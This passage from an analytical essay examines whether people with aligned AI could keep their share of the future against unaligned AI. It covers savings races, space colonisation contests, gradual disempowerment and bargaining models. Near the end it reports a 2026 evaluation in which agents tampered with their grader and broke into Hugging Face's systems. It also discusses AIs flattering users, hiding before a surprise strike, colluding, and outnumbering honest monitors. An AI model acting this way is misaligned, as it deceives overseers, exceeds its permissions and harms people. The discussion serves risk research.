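Rapid growth might also stop before the AI caught up. An AI that grew by 30% a year for 197 years would have more than 10²² times what it started with, but it could have reached no further than 197 light-years. The AI would have about 3% of the total if such growth ended for everyone after fifty years, and about 9% if it ended after a hundred.

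### Why the savers have not won already

Some people have always saved more than others, yet they haven't ended up owning everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain this by the fact that machines have so far needed workers. As the rich bought more machines, workers became scarce by comparison, so wages rose and each machine earned less. Once AI and robots can do all the work, this check on savers' wealth disappears. Trammell and Patel expect that nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are richest at that point, save the most and invest for long-run growth.

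Large fortunes have also tended to break up after their owners died, because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that a few people who valued accumulation for its own sake could come to dominate the economy if they lived forever or could bind a trust to their wishes. Imas replied that human preferences don't usually work that way, since people tire of having more and want others to admire them, but had no answer to the point that a few exceptions might be enough. An unaligned AI could easily be such an exception, because it need not die or care what anyone thinks of it.

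Trammell also pointed out that the return on an investment depends on what its owner wants to buy. One robot might build a hundred more in a year, while the number of ballet dancers stayed the same. Robots would become much cheaper relative to ballet tickets. Someone saving up for the ballet would gain far less by waiting than an AI that wanted robots, so people might save less than the AI even if they were equally patient.

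### Taxing the savers

Christiano suggests that the majority could recover some of its loss by taxing savers. In the example with 30% returns, a 10% tax on the AI's returns would slow the growth of its wealth to 27% a year, the same rate as people's.

Trammell and Patel discuss a minimum rate of spending, which would have much the same effect. American foundations must already spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel think this rule will matter little once returns are many times higher, because the foundations will keep growing anyway. But people's share of the future depends on whose wealth grows faster. In the example, a 5% rule would cut the AI's growth to about 25%, which is slower than people's. Deciding what counts as spending would be difficult, because an AI could spend its money on persuading voters.

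Investment also moves to wherever taxes are lowest. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new money into the other, the holdings in the low-tax country will be twice as large as those in the high-tax one after around a decade at 5% returns, or after a year at most at 100% returns. Trammell and Patel add that factories might work in international waters or outer space, beyond any government's reach, and that one country that refused to join a global tax could attract enough investment to outgrow all the others.

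A tax on saving falls on patient people as well as on the AI, so it reduces the wealth that holds the AI's share down. To avoid this, governments would have to tax unaligned AIs while sparing patient people, which requires knowing who really controls each fortune.

### Whether patience favours good values

Christiano once saw the advantage of patience as a good thing, arguing in *Why might the future be good?* that natural selection favours people who care about the long run once each generation can pass on its values. Patient investors grow richer, and people who care about the next century may have more children. They also use their political influence to shape that century instead of winning today's arguments. After a thousand years, the most influential people would be the heirs of those who had cared about that distant future.

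He also thought that most of what people want for the far future is fairly generous. He expected a future based on everyone's long-term wishes to be, by his own standards, perhaps ten times worse than one based on his values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

One commenter doubted that machines with stable values would survive long enough for this to happen, because they might be less efficient than rivals that didn't keep their values intact. Christiano answered that a competitor that couldn't reason about the future would be weak in the long run and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

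In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) objects that fanatics care about the future too. In Crawford's model, 1% of people care about the long run and have good values, 0.2% are fanatics, and the rest think mostly about the present. Crawford sets the growth rates at 1.5 for the first group, 1.8 for the fanatics and 1 for everyone else. The first group's share of the population rises to just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

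Crawford chose these rates for illustration and concedes that no fanatical group is likely to grow faster forever. The example still shows that selection for patience is different from selection for good values. Crawford also explains why thoughtful people might lose ground even to those who ignore the future. Thoughtful people hesitate because they know that drastic actions can go badly wrong and that they may be mistaken about what is right, while someone with only short-term goals may reshape an institution without considering either risk.

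An unaligned AI is patient by assumption, so Christiano's argument cannot show that people will outlast it. At best, equally patient people will keep up with it.

### What moral limits cost

Some people would refuse to lie, exploit or kill for a larger share of the future. Christiano accepts that a rival without such scruples could gain an advantage over them. He thinks strong scruples would probably make the strategy-stealing assumption false, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. Joe Carlsmith points out that this disadvantage would remain even if aligned AI were no harder to build than any other kind, because an AI that served people's values perfectly would share their scruples.

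A rule against lying is the simplest example, but people can lose ground without following any fixed rules. Suppose they would keep 99 units if they copied a rival's strategy based on forced labour, and 92 if they didn't. If they consider the suffering as bad as losing ten units, copying the strategy leaves them with the equivalent of 89. They are right to refuse, but they still lose seven units to a rival that doesn't mind suffering.

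Honesty can be a competitive advantage, because others prefer to deal with people who keep their promises. Crawford also mentions willingness to compromise as one way that people with good values might gain influence. But an AI that could run its own mines, factories and army would have little need for partners, so it would lose little if nobody trusted it. Carlsmith warns against taking much comfort from the success of liberal societies, because a hundred years of history covers very few of the possible ways to organize a society.

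Nobody has a good estimate of how much these limits would disadvantage people, but the effect could add up quickly. If ruthlessness raised an AI's growth from 27% to 30% a year, the AI would catch up with people in 197 years, even if neither side spent anything on itself.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

Carlsmith distinguishes arms races, which leave every side worse off, from real failures of the assumption, and this distinction also applies in space. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer might race across space and use up much of what they reach to go faster. Both have uses for those resources, so both would gain by agreeing to slow down. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help people make agreements like this.

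Other contests have a participant who gains by racing. Carlsmith's hard case is a rival with locust-like values, which treats growing and consuming resources as fast as possible as an end in itself. It might burn all of a galaxy it has just reached to get to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would see that as a terrible waste of metal. The locust values the burning itself, so it has no reason to stop, and Carlsmith compares cooperating with it to cooperating with a leopard.

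Greenblatt's hope that negotiation will prevent most of the waste depends on such values being rare. They probably would be if people and AI systems chose their values carefully. Carlsmith worries that competition would partly determine which values become common, since an agent that comes to want power for its own sake may compete slightly better than one that wants it only as a means. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave the example of a von Neumann probe, a machine that lands in a solar system and builds copies of itself to send to others. The probe behaves as if it could never have enough solar systems, whatever its designers wanted.

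Carlsmith isn't certain that a future full of locusts would be worthless. They would have to be intelligent to build spacecraft and outwit their rivals, and they might be conscious if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. He suggests that people might see such a world as they see nature, which contains both beauty and a great deal of suffering. He still thinks it could be very bad, and that the best futures would probably require keeping such values in check.

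### A contest for a second galaxy

Wei Dai used a small model to show how a race can waste resources. Two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each can burn some of what it has to send out more or faster ships, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to how much they burn. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

If A burns a little more, it loses that amount and gains b/(a + b)² times as much. A should keep burning until the extra gain equals the extra loss. When both players do this, each burns 0.25, half of what it has. They split the new galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each, whereas they could have had 1 each if neither had raced.

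Dai considered only equal players, but the same formula applies when a majority holds 0.99 of the old galaxy and an AI holds 0.01. The AI burns everything, because each unit it burns wins it nine. The majority burns only 0.09, because beyond that it would burn more than it gained. The AI gets 0.10 of the new galaxy. The majority keeps 0.90 of the old one and wins 0.90 of the new one, for a total of 1.80.

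The majority could instead divide into 99 groups and copy the AI, as in Taylor's theorem. All hundred parties would then burn everything they had, and each would receive 1% of the new galaxy. This would hold the AI to 1%, but it would destroy the entire first galaxy and leave the majority with only 0.99 of a galaxy, which is a larger share of a much smaller total.

| Contest | Burned | First side ends with | Second side ends with |
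|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal players (Dai's case) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Majority with 0.99, AI with 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| The same, with 99 groups copying the AI | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Two equal players, the second a locust | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The majority and the AI would both gain from an agreement that gave the AI between 5% and 10% of the two galaxies. Dividing everything 99 to 1 would give the AI only 0.02, less than the 0.10 it can get by racing. A small party can therefore get more than its starting share even if nobody burns anything, much as it can by threatening destruction.

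In the last row of the table, each player again starts with half of the first galaxy, but the second player is now a locust, which places no value on what it keeps and so burns its whole half. The first player does best by burning about 0.21, which wins it only 29% of the new galaxy. If it burned its whole half too, it would win half of the new galaxy but have nothing left of the old one, and would finish with 0.50 instead of 0.59.

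If the locust only wanted new territory, the first player could offer it three quarters of the new galaxy in return for not racing, and both would be better off. No such offer would work on a locust that valued the burning itself, which is the case that worries Carlsmith.

### Whether speed is worth the price

Dai's model assumes that burning more always wins more. The economist Robin Hanson had given a reason to expect this long before. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined settlers who land at a star, build up a colony and launch more ships:

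1. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first owns it.
2. If the settlers at the front can multiply while keeping up with everyone else, some of them will give up a little of that growth to travel faster.
3. They pull ahead, and their descendants become the new front.
4. This continues until no growth is left to give up. On average, only one of all the ships that a colony launches survives to found another.

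Settlers who hold back fall behind, so those left at the front are the ones who spent the most on speed, whether or not they enjoy burning resources. Hanson assumed that settlers differ in what they want and that the race has lasted long enough for selection to work.

Selection is strongest at the front, so less competitive settlers might still find unused resources behind it. Dai asked in a 1998 exchange whether selection pressure would apply only at the borders of each region and leave the interior almost untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to be sure. In Hanson's own paper, large amounts of resources remain unused behind the front because so few settlers stay.

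Greenblatt tentatively thought that a civilization could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed using a tiny fraction of its resources, so burning more would gain it almost nothing. Greenblatt had not looked into this closely, but it agrees with Sandberg's *Space races* (2018). Sandberg calculated that if a civilization turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the probes can travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. With half of the matter in probes, they reach 87% of light speed. With a tenth they reach 99.5%, and with a hundredth 99.995%.

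The last step reduces the number of probes by nine tenths and raises their speed by only half a percent, but over a billion light-years the faster probes arrive about five million years earlier. That lead is enough to win a galaxy if the first to land owns it. So rivals can have a reason to use more resources to go faster, even if reaching near-maximum speed takes few, as Greenblatt says.

Dust and gas between the stars give them a reason to stop. At these speeds, hitting a grain of dust is like hitting a bomb, and the gas acts as a beam of radiation. Heavier shielding helps, but Sandberg expects other obstacles to eventually set a limit. He also concludes that a civilization would use very little of the reachable universe to power its expansion. The matter in one solar system would be enough to send more than five million kilograms of probes to each of 10²² stars at 96% of light speed.

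Dai accepted that tiny gains in speed might not matter much, but argued that rivals could send more ships instead, including warships. Sandberg similarly allows that once everyone's probes travel as fast as possible, rivals might keep launching more, hoping that one arrives first or that a competitor's breaks down.

Much of the disagreement depends on how far a probe can travel in one journey. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations and there are many stars to burn along the way. Sandberg's probes can fly directly to another galaxy, so there are few generations and little need to burn anything after the first launch. Dai suggested that direct journeys might be practical only up to perhaps ten times the usual distance between galaxies. Colonies in the middle would then keep finding new targets, and the race would look more like Hanson's.

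Sandberg's work is also a reason to doubt the 10% share that Dai's formula gives a group with 1% of resources. Below the speed limit, a richer group can send the same probes to the same places a little faster and take everything, unless the poorer group surprises it. At the speed limit, extra wealth no longer makes probes faster, and chance matters more. The poorer group might therefore end up with nothing, or with far more than 10%.

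### Leaving before deciding

In a race to the stars, people who want time to think may not have to launch immediately. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes to a destination 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years. If the other group launched immediately, its slower probes would take 361 years. If it first gathered resources from nearby stars, it could launch faster probes and arrive after 214 years, though it would lose the race if it gathered for less than seven years or more than forty. The first group could have used the same method, so the example shows that launching early can be a mistake, not that the poorer side has an advantage.

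People also don't have to decide how to use a galaxy before they send a probe to it. They can program the probe to settle the galaxy, protect it and wait for instructions, which is a nearly pure case of flexible influence. That program would take up almost no storage compared with the other information the probe needs to navigate and build a colony. Even if it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would fall only a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years.

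However, the order has to stay intact during the journey and in every copy that the probe makes of itself. Computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than living things can. Carlsmith notes that a rival that doesn't care what its descendants value can skip this work. The rival's advantage would be small if each galaxy could be reached by a single launch from home, and larger if settlers spread in many short hops, because each hop could produce a colony that ignored its instructions.

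Settlers must then defend the resources they reach. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave perhaps an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and estimated that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people talk about space warfare. One argument for optimism, from Sandberg, is that defenders could destroy their own resources before an invader took them, so that the invader would use up more resources than it gained. But that wouldn't deter an invader that was happy to see the resources destroyed.

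The 20% estimate also leaves out the race to claim new galaxies. Strong defences protect galaxies that someone already holds, including a locust's. In the last row of the table, the locust takes 71% of the new galaxy without attacking anybody. The same commenter recognized this as a separate danger, since a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect.

Sandberg doesn't expect settling space to waste much, but warns that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰, because most of that value may come from using them in the very distant future. People could still wait to decide what to use the resources for, but they would have to set any rules against early use before the first probes launch, since nobody can enforce an agreement once settlers are far enough apart.

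## Whether people keep control once their work is not needed

Most people own little besides their ability to work. The 99-to-1 case leaves this out because it treats people as a single owner of 99% of the world's resources. If AI did nearly all the work, many people could lose their share of that 99% even if no unaligned AI outcompeted them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that everyone could lose their share of the future even if no AI plots to seize power and each system is aligned with its designers' intentions.

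### Systems that have needed people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from completely.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so one that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses.
3. AI does the work better or more cheaply, so companies and governments replace people with it. Those that refuse lose out to those that don't. A strike then achieves nothing, and nobody has to keep people healthy or educated to keep the economy running.
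4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI pursues the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

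People can buy coffee because they earn money and because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn it too. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, both shares could fall, leaving less reason to grow coffee.

Governments similarly depend on taxpayers. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too. Cultures have also depended on people, because a way of life that left people unable to work used to die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post mostly critical of the paper, calls this a great point, because a culture could now be very bad for people and still spread.

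Kulveit and colleagues expect the replacement of human workers by AI to speed itself up. A company can copy an AI for the price of the computers, whereas a person takes years to train, and the employer must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay payroll taxes. People who expect AI to replace them also have less reason to learn the job, so it replaces them sooner.

In the milder loss they describe, people might stay comfortable while a growing share of the economy goes to projects nobody chose. In the more severe one, AI might outbid people for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

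### Where the money would go

The argument is persuasive about wages but weaker about power, because income that no longer goes to workers has to go to someone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from property, which people own. If AI systems do earn wages, copies are so easy to make that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them. Competition also doesn't force anyone to give an AI its own property, since an owner can let an AI invest unsupervised and still keep the profits.

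When machines replace human work, income shifts toward the people who own the most property. Suppose ten people share an income of 100. Each earns 6 in wages, and the other 40 comes from property, of which one person gets 31 and the other nine get 1 each. The nine together have 63% of the income. If machines take over the work and the whole 100 goes to owners in the same proportions as before, the nine get 22.5%. If the economy also grows tenfold, each of the nine gets 25 instead of 7, but their combined share has still fallen by almost two thirds.

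The strategy-stealing assumption could be fully true in this example, since no unaligned AI has gained anything and people as a whole still have all the income. But an aligned AI that copies the best available strategy preserves its owner's share, which doesn't help someone who started with nothing. Taylor's theorem has the same limit because it covers what a coalition wins, not how its members divide it.

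Property is also easier to lose than the ability to work. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry. In a world without wages, nearly everyone is in the pensioner's position. They depend on the state to enforce their property rights, even though the state no longer needs them. Access to good investments matters too. In a discussion of the post, a defender of the paper observed that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in several leading AI companies. Someone replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much, so the rules favour the few people allowed to invest.

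### Whether owners would notice

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that everyone would lose power if people had solved alignment with few resources. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep what they have. They would ask their AI systems how a proposed change was likely to affect them, and reject it if the answer was that they would lose control. Each could do this out of self-interest, without any agreement with the others. But Greenblatt worries that some people would use AI to take power from the rest.

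*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion. It offers the guess that, if alignment is solved, a future in which all people lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The post argues that the few dozen people who lead the most important governments and AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and could all have truthful advisers. It also argues that the problem is less urgent than a sudden takeover, because people could see a gradual loss begin and respond with the help of better AI.

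One of the paper's authors thought this exaggerated how much such leaders control. Officials still collect taxes in the British monarch's name, but the monarch has very little say in how the government spends them. A government's AI might likewise serve the institution rather than the person at its head. But kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to them, so the example fits a struggle for power better than a slow loss that nobody notices.

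A stronger reply is that keeping humans in control can make a group less powerful. Suppose two groups each have their own AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B gives the same order but requires that its human members stay in control. If only the more powerful group survives, A survives, but its people no longer control anything.

Greenblatt asked why only one group should survive, and whether B's condition sets it back once or continually. If the groups start with equal power and B loses a tenth of its power once, it still has 47% of the total power. If B instead loses 1% relative to the other group every week, its share falls to 37% after a year and about 7% after five years.

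Understood this way, gradual disempowerment belongs with the competitive disadvantages that Carlsmith thinks would remain even if aligned AI were no harder to build than any other kind. Like people who refuse to lie, people who insist on staying in control have a goal that their rivals lack. How much this holds them back depends on what control involves. A board that spends a week on a decision will fall far behind one that lets an AI decide in seconds. But Christiano's plan only requires owners to decide what the profits are eventually for, and to be able to correct the AI in the meantime. That should put them at much less of a disadvantage than approving every decision would.

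Good advice also protects people better from dangers they can avoid on their own than from dangers they can avoid only if others cooperate. If only one person in a hundred followed their AI's advice about how to invest, that person would still keep their own share, even though people as a whole might lose most of their influence. But if half of the companies in a race sign an agreement to stop because their AI systems advise it, and the other half refuse, the race continues and everyone bears the consequences.

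David Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, thinks that even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve this second kind of problem. He isn't certain, and says the question for him is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. Nobody in these exchanges had evidence either way.

### A version that relies on slightly misaligned AI

The post's attempt at the strongest version of the paper's case starts with about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they flatter users and play down bad news about the long run. Customers like this, so the companies stop spending money on making the systems honest. People come to think that an AI has a right to spend some resources on its own projects, even pointless ones, partly because this belief justifies what people are already doing.

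Some people see what is happening and try to keep their share by investing, but it shrinks anyway. They find the AI business distasteful, so they start fewer AI companies than others do, and those who join in tend to adopt views that make them comfortable with it. The only AI systems competitive enough to manage their money are also slightly misaligned.

This scenario is more believable than one where perfectly loyal AI systems leave all their owners powerless. It also involves people who don't have aligned AI, so it doesn't count against Christiano's claim about people who do. According to the post, such mild misalignment probably wouldn't last for years while millions of AI systems worked on alignment. Those systems would probably either help fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be the more familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

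Power can become concentrated without any of these extra conditions. This can happen even with perfectly aligned AI and no coup, as wages disappear and governments find they can manage without most of their citizens.

### Bargaining with an AI that needs nobody

Economists and philosophers have also built formal models of what happens to people when AI depends on them less. These models mostly concern AI that isn't fully aligned, so they don't directly test the strategy-stealing assumption, which is about people with aligned AI. They are more useful for showing what people could fall back on if alignment failed, though one also applies to bargaining among people.

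*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats people and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources. Let x be the share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, x is a fifth. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people.

An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most 1 − θ, because that is all their help adds. Provided that this is also enough to keep them working, both sides can gain from a deal only if

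x < 1 − θ.

In the example, people can end up better off as long as the AI needs them for more than a fifth of its output. Once it doesn't need them at all, no way of dividing the output would make both sides better off than they would be without each other. The condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, so people are safer with a highly capable AI that still needs them than with a mediocre one that doesn't.

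People might also have leverage if they could damage the AI. The model counts this leverage as the fraction of the AI's potential output that they could destroy, and adds it to 1 − θ. If they can do only a fixed amount of damage, that fraction shrinks as the AI's output grows.

A peaceful deal can still leave people worse off than before AI existed. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed, and by then the AI may be able to outbid people for land and energy. People would accept a poor offer because refusing it would leave them even worse off.

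Next, Mohseni lets the AI care about people. It gives weight α to their welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. When it no longer needs them, they can be better off than before AI only if α is more than

κx / (κx + 0.63),

where κ is how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources, and 0.63 is people's welfare before AI in the model's units. With x at a fifth, the required weight is 24% when κ is 1, 76% when κ is 10 and 97% when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on how one measures welfare, and the rise towards 100% depends on the AI's appetite for resources growing without limit. If people learned to do more with less at the same pace, the requirement would level off.

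The conflict disappears at α = 1, the case closest to Christiano's aligned AI. The formula is therefore a reason not to rely on an AI that is only fairly well aligned.

The model is more relevant to strategy-stealing if AI is only a tool. The other party is then whoever controls the AI, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else. If many similar groups can supply what the controllers need, the groups undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A single group that controls all the advanced chips can bargain for much more. In an example that Mohseni computed, a small elite of this kind stayed better off than before AI until AI was nearly independent, even if the AI cared nothing for it. The rest of the population needed a high degree of alignment to stay better off from a much earlier point. People could therefore be better off on average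 while most were worse off.

### Whether a patient AI would leave people something

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful, despite assuming an AI that gives human welfare no weight. If people can punish theft, the AI trades with them. If they can't punish it but can move to the territory of a rival AI, it takes less so that they stay. If they are trapped, it may tax them, as a settled dictator does, instead of taking everything. If it has only one chance to take what they have, they can produce only enough to live on until it pays them in advance.

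The third case shows how the reasoning works. Suppose the AI can seize 100 units this year and only 10 a year afterwards, because people stop bothering to produce. Or it can tax them 60 every year. Taxing is better if the AI values a unit next year at no less than

(100 − 60) / (100 − 10) ≈ 0.44

of a unit now. Thompson expects an AI that never grows old to be at least this patient, and warns that designing AI to care only about the short term could backfire. The worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish it nor escape.

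All of this depends on people producing something the AI wants. If their work were worth so little that a tax brought in 10 a year, the AI would gain more by seizing the 100 at once, however patient it was. Thompson answers that, because of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better at everything may leave simple work to people so that it can spend its computing power on harder problems. Mohseni objects that people's work would have to be worth more to the AI than the resources they need. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

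Thompson gives good reasons to expect restraint while AI still needs human workers. Those reasons no longer apply once people's work is not needed, which is the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

### Whether helpful AI would survive competition

People who begin with aligned AI also have to keep it aligned through many generations of new models. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model this as natural selection. AI systems spread by earning resources that go toward more copies, and helping people uses up a fraction c of those resources in each cycle of training and release. In a fraction p of the cycles, a shared failure hits every copy of a system. People can then choose which copies to restore, so helping people works as a kind of insurance against these failures.

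Suppose people always restore the right copies and the AI can't repair itself. Selection then favours systems that help people in a fraction p/c of their actions, up to a maximum of 1, where p is the chance of failure in each cycle and c is the penalty for helping. If p is 2% and c is 10%, the fraction is only a fifth. It falls to zero if the AI's own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of what people can provide. It also falls to zero if the AI can't repair itself but people restore the right copies less than about 86% of the time.

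People may also die out even if AI gives them some help. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened, using a version of their model in which a larger human population can repair more. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the population to keep growing. In one of the others, which they describe as an example, AI multiplied too fast at the start and people declined towards extinction.

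People can also punish unhelpful systems by limiting how fast they spread, but harsher punishment isn't always better. In one example, selection favours systems that really help if the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Above 56%, it favours systems that only look helpful, because inspectors sometimes penalize the helpful ones by mistake. Judging systems carefully also takes work and benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to leave it to others.

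The result depends heavily on c, the share of resources that helping people takes up, which also links the model to the strategy-stealing assumption. Lo and Zhao's helpful AI spends resources on people in every cycle. Christiano's would reinvest as its rivals do and save the proceeds for its users, spending only what is needed to keep them alive and in control. If that took 0.1% of its resources instead of 10%, and people still restored the right copies, selection in the same example would favour fully helpful AI until the AI's own capacity for repair was more than nineteen times that of people. A low c would therefore give people a great deal of time, but not an unlimited amount.

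In Mohseni's simpler model of the same problem, the outcome depends on who does the monitoring. Suppose aligned systems leave people 20% of resources, and monitors catch 60% of misaligned systems and take half of what those have. The expected penalty is 30%, which is more than the 20% aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a third of it, because too few honest monitors remain to keep the expected penalty above 20%.

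Besides penalties from monitors, Mohseni counts what a misaligned system loses when its developers retire it or its customers leave. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out the organizations that develop and deploy AI, and they present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

### What would show who is right

Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century. A steep fall would show that AI was replacing workers rather than just helping them. But it wouldn't settle the argument between Kulveit et al. and their critics, because both sides expect wages to disappear once AI can do everything.

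Figures on ownership would be better evidence of concentration. If a shrinking number of people owned the companies and machines that earned the income, most people would be losing influence even while average income rose. The stronger claim that everyone loses control would need evidence that owners had tried and failed to redirect large parts of the economy. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still depends on people, since that would show how long people have any leverage.

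People already delegate work on a scale no one could follow step by step. Lo and Zhao mention that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a famous problem about fluid flow. They also describe an OpenAI evaluation that year in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Some 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Owning an AI evidently doesn't guarantee control over what it does. Because those agents were not obeying their owner, the episode is evidence of failed alignment and only weak evidence about whether obedient AI would leave its owners powerless.

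## When a majority stops a minority instead of copying it

People who hold 99% of the world's resources could stop an unaligned AI that holds 1% rather than copy it. They could cut off its electricity, seize its money or forbid anyone to trade with it. Christiano ends by pointing out that a large enough group of people can do this, which makes the 99-to-1 case look safer than the symmetry argument does. But they would have to notice the AI in time and act together, and the powers they would need are dangerous in themselves.

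Acting together is hard even when everyone would gain. Suppose an AI holds 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of people hold 1% each. The AI will grow to 9% unless somebody stops it, and stopping it now would use up 0.5% of the world's resources. Together, the groups would save eight percentage points by spending half a point. A group acting alone would spend the same half point and save only about 0.08 of a point for itself, so each group would rather leave it to the others.

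### Why AIs might unite more easily

The ninth failure on Christiano's list is that some agents may find it easier to coordinate because their goals are easier to state and reason about. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. If A and B measure how well an outcome satisfies each of them, they can replace themselves with a single AI that maximizes

wA + (1 − w)B,

where w is a weight that they settle by bargaining. The formula covers every later decision, including ones that can't be divided between them, such as whether to start a war. Neither AI has to guard against the other any longer.

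People who haven't decided what they want have nothing to put in place of A and B. They could write down their best guesses, but the merged AI would then act on those. They would have settled their values in a hurry, which the plan was meant to avoid.

The division into 99 equal groups hides this problem. The AI is one agent, but if everyone owned the same amount, each group would contain about 80 million people who had to act as effectively as a single agent. If five AIs with 1% each merged into a bloc of 5%, the groups would have to be larger still, because people would need 19 groups of 5% to match it. If each of those groups were half as effective as the bloc, the limit on the AIs' share would rise from 5% to about 9.5%.

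*AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no more capable than people could have the advantage if they outnumbered us, controlled more resources and coordinated against us. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 showed some of this coordination. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. But these agents came from one company and were working on one evaluation, so their behavior is weak evidence about whether AIs with different goals would merge.

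### Joining forces before agreeing on values

Christiano suggests several ways for people to combine their influence without first agreeing on what it is for. One is a lottery. Suppose ten groups hold 1% of the world's resources each, and an important technology is out of reach for anyone with less than 10%. If the groups work separately, they fall behind and end up with 0.8% each. If they hold a lottery for control of the whole 10%, each group expects

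0.1 × 10% = 1%,

which is exactly what it put in. The winner can afford the technology, so the ten groups' combined share doesn't shrink.

But nine of the ten groups end up with nothing, and many people would prefer a guaranteed 0.8%. The lottery is easier to accept if the groups expect to eventually reach similar conclusions. If each group valued resources held by another group half as much as its own, losing would leave it with the equivalent of 5%.

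The groups could instead put their resources into a joint venture and divide what it earns equally. Each would get its 1% without gambling, and they would only have to agree that the venture should earn as much as possible. That suits undecided people well, but some ways of earning money aren't neutral. For example, the most profitable mine might lie under a mountain that one group considers sacred.

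Christiano's other remedy is to let members vote to overrule particular uses of the shared resources. The rules would have to let a majority block the mine but not take the minority's share of the profits. Otherwise six groups could take the other four groups' shares, much as members of a coalition can desert one another in Taylor's games. Voting also takes time, so members would have to vote only on the few decisions that matter most.

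These arrangements look adequate for gathering influence, because money can be divided later. They are less suited to deciding whether to attack a suspected rival, because a partial attack may be worse than none and the members may not have time to vote.

### An AI that strikes first

Beren Millidge expects people to resist a takeover spontaneously. If someone is taking over, "you all band together to beat him", he says in the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025). That requires everyone to see the takeover coming.

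A commenter on Christiano's post thought an unaligned AI, or a group of people using one, would hide from the majority until it could wipe out nearly everyone in a single strike. The commenter believed that attack is so much easier than defence with current technology that attackers with a quarter of one percent of the world's resources would have a high chance of success. Destroying the AI first might be an equally good strategy for people, but they can't use it against an opponent they don't know exists.

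Someone correctly replied that Christiano had already discussed human fragility, recklessness and people's other preferences, but none of these quite covers the commenter's point about secrecy. The AI knows about people before they know about it, so the situation is not symmetrical even if both sides have the same weapons.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs that can do most of what people can) would often fail to stop bad ones. Byrnes's reasons are that attack is easier than defence, that the good AGIs may lack resources, and that people wouldn't trust them enough. For example, people might require a defending AI to ask permission before breaking into a suspicious computer, while an attacking AI could break in without asking. Byrnes also doubts that better cybersecurity, global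 coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem.

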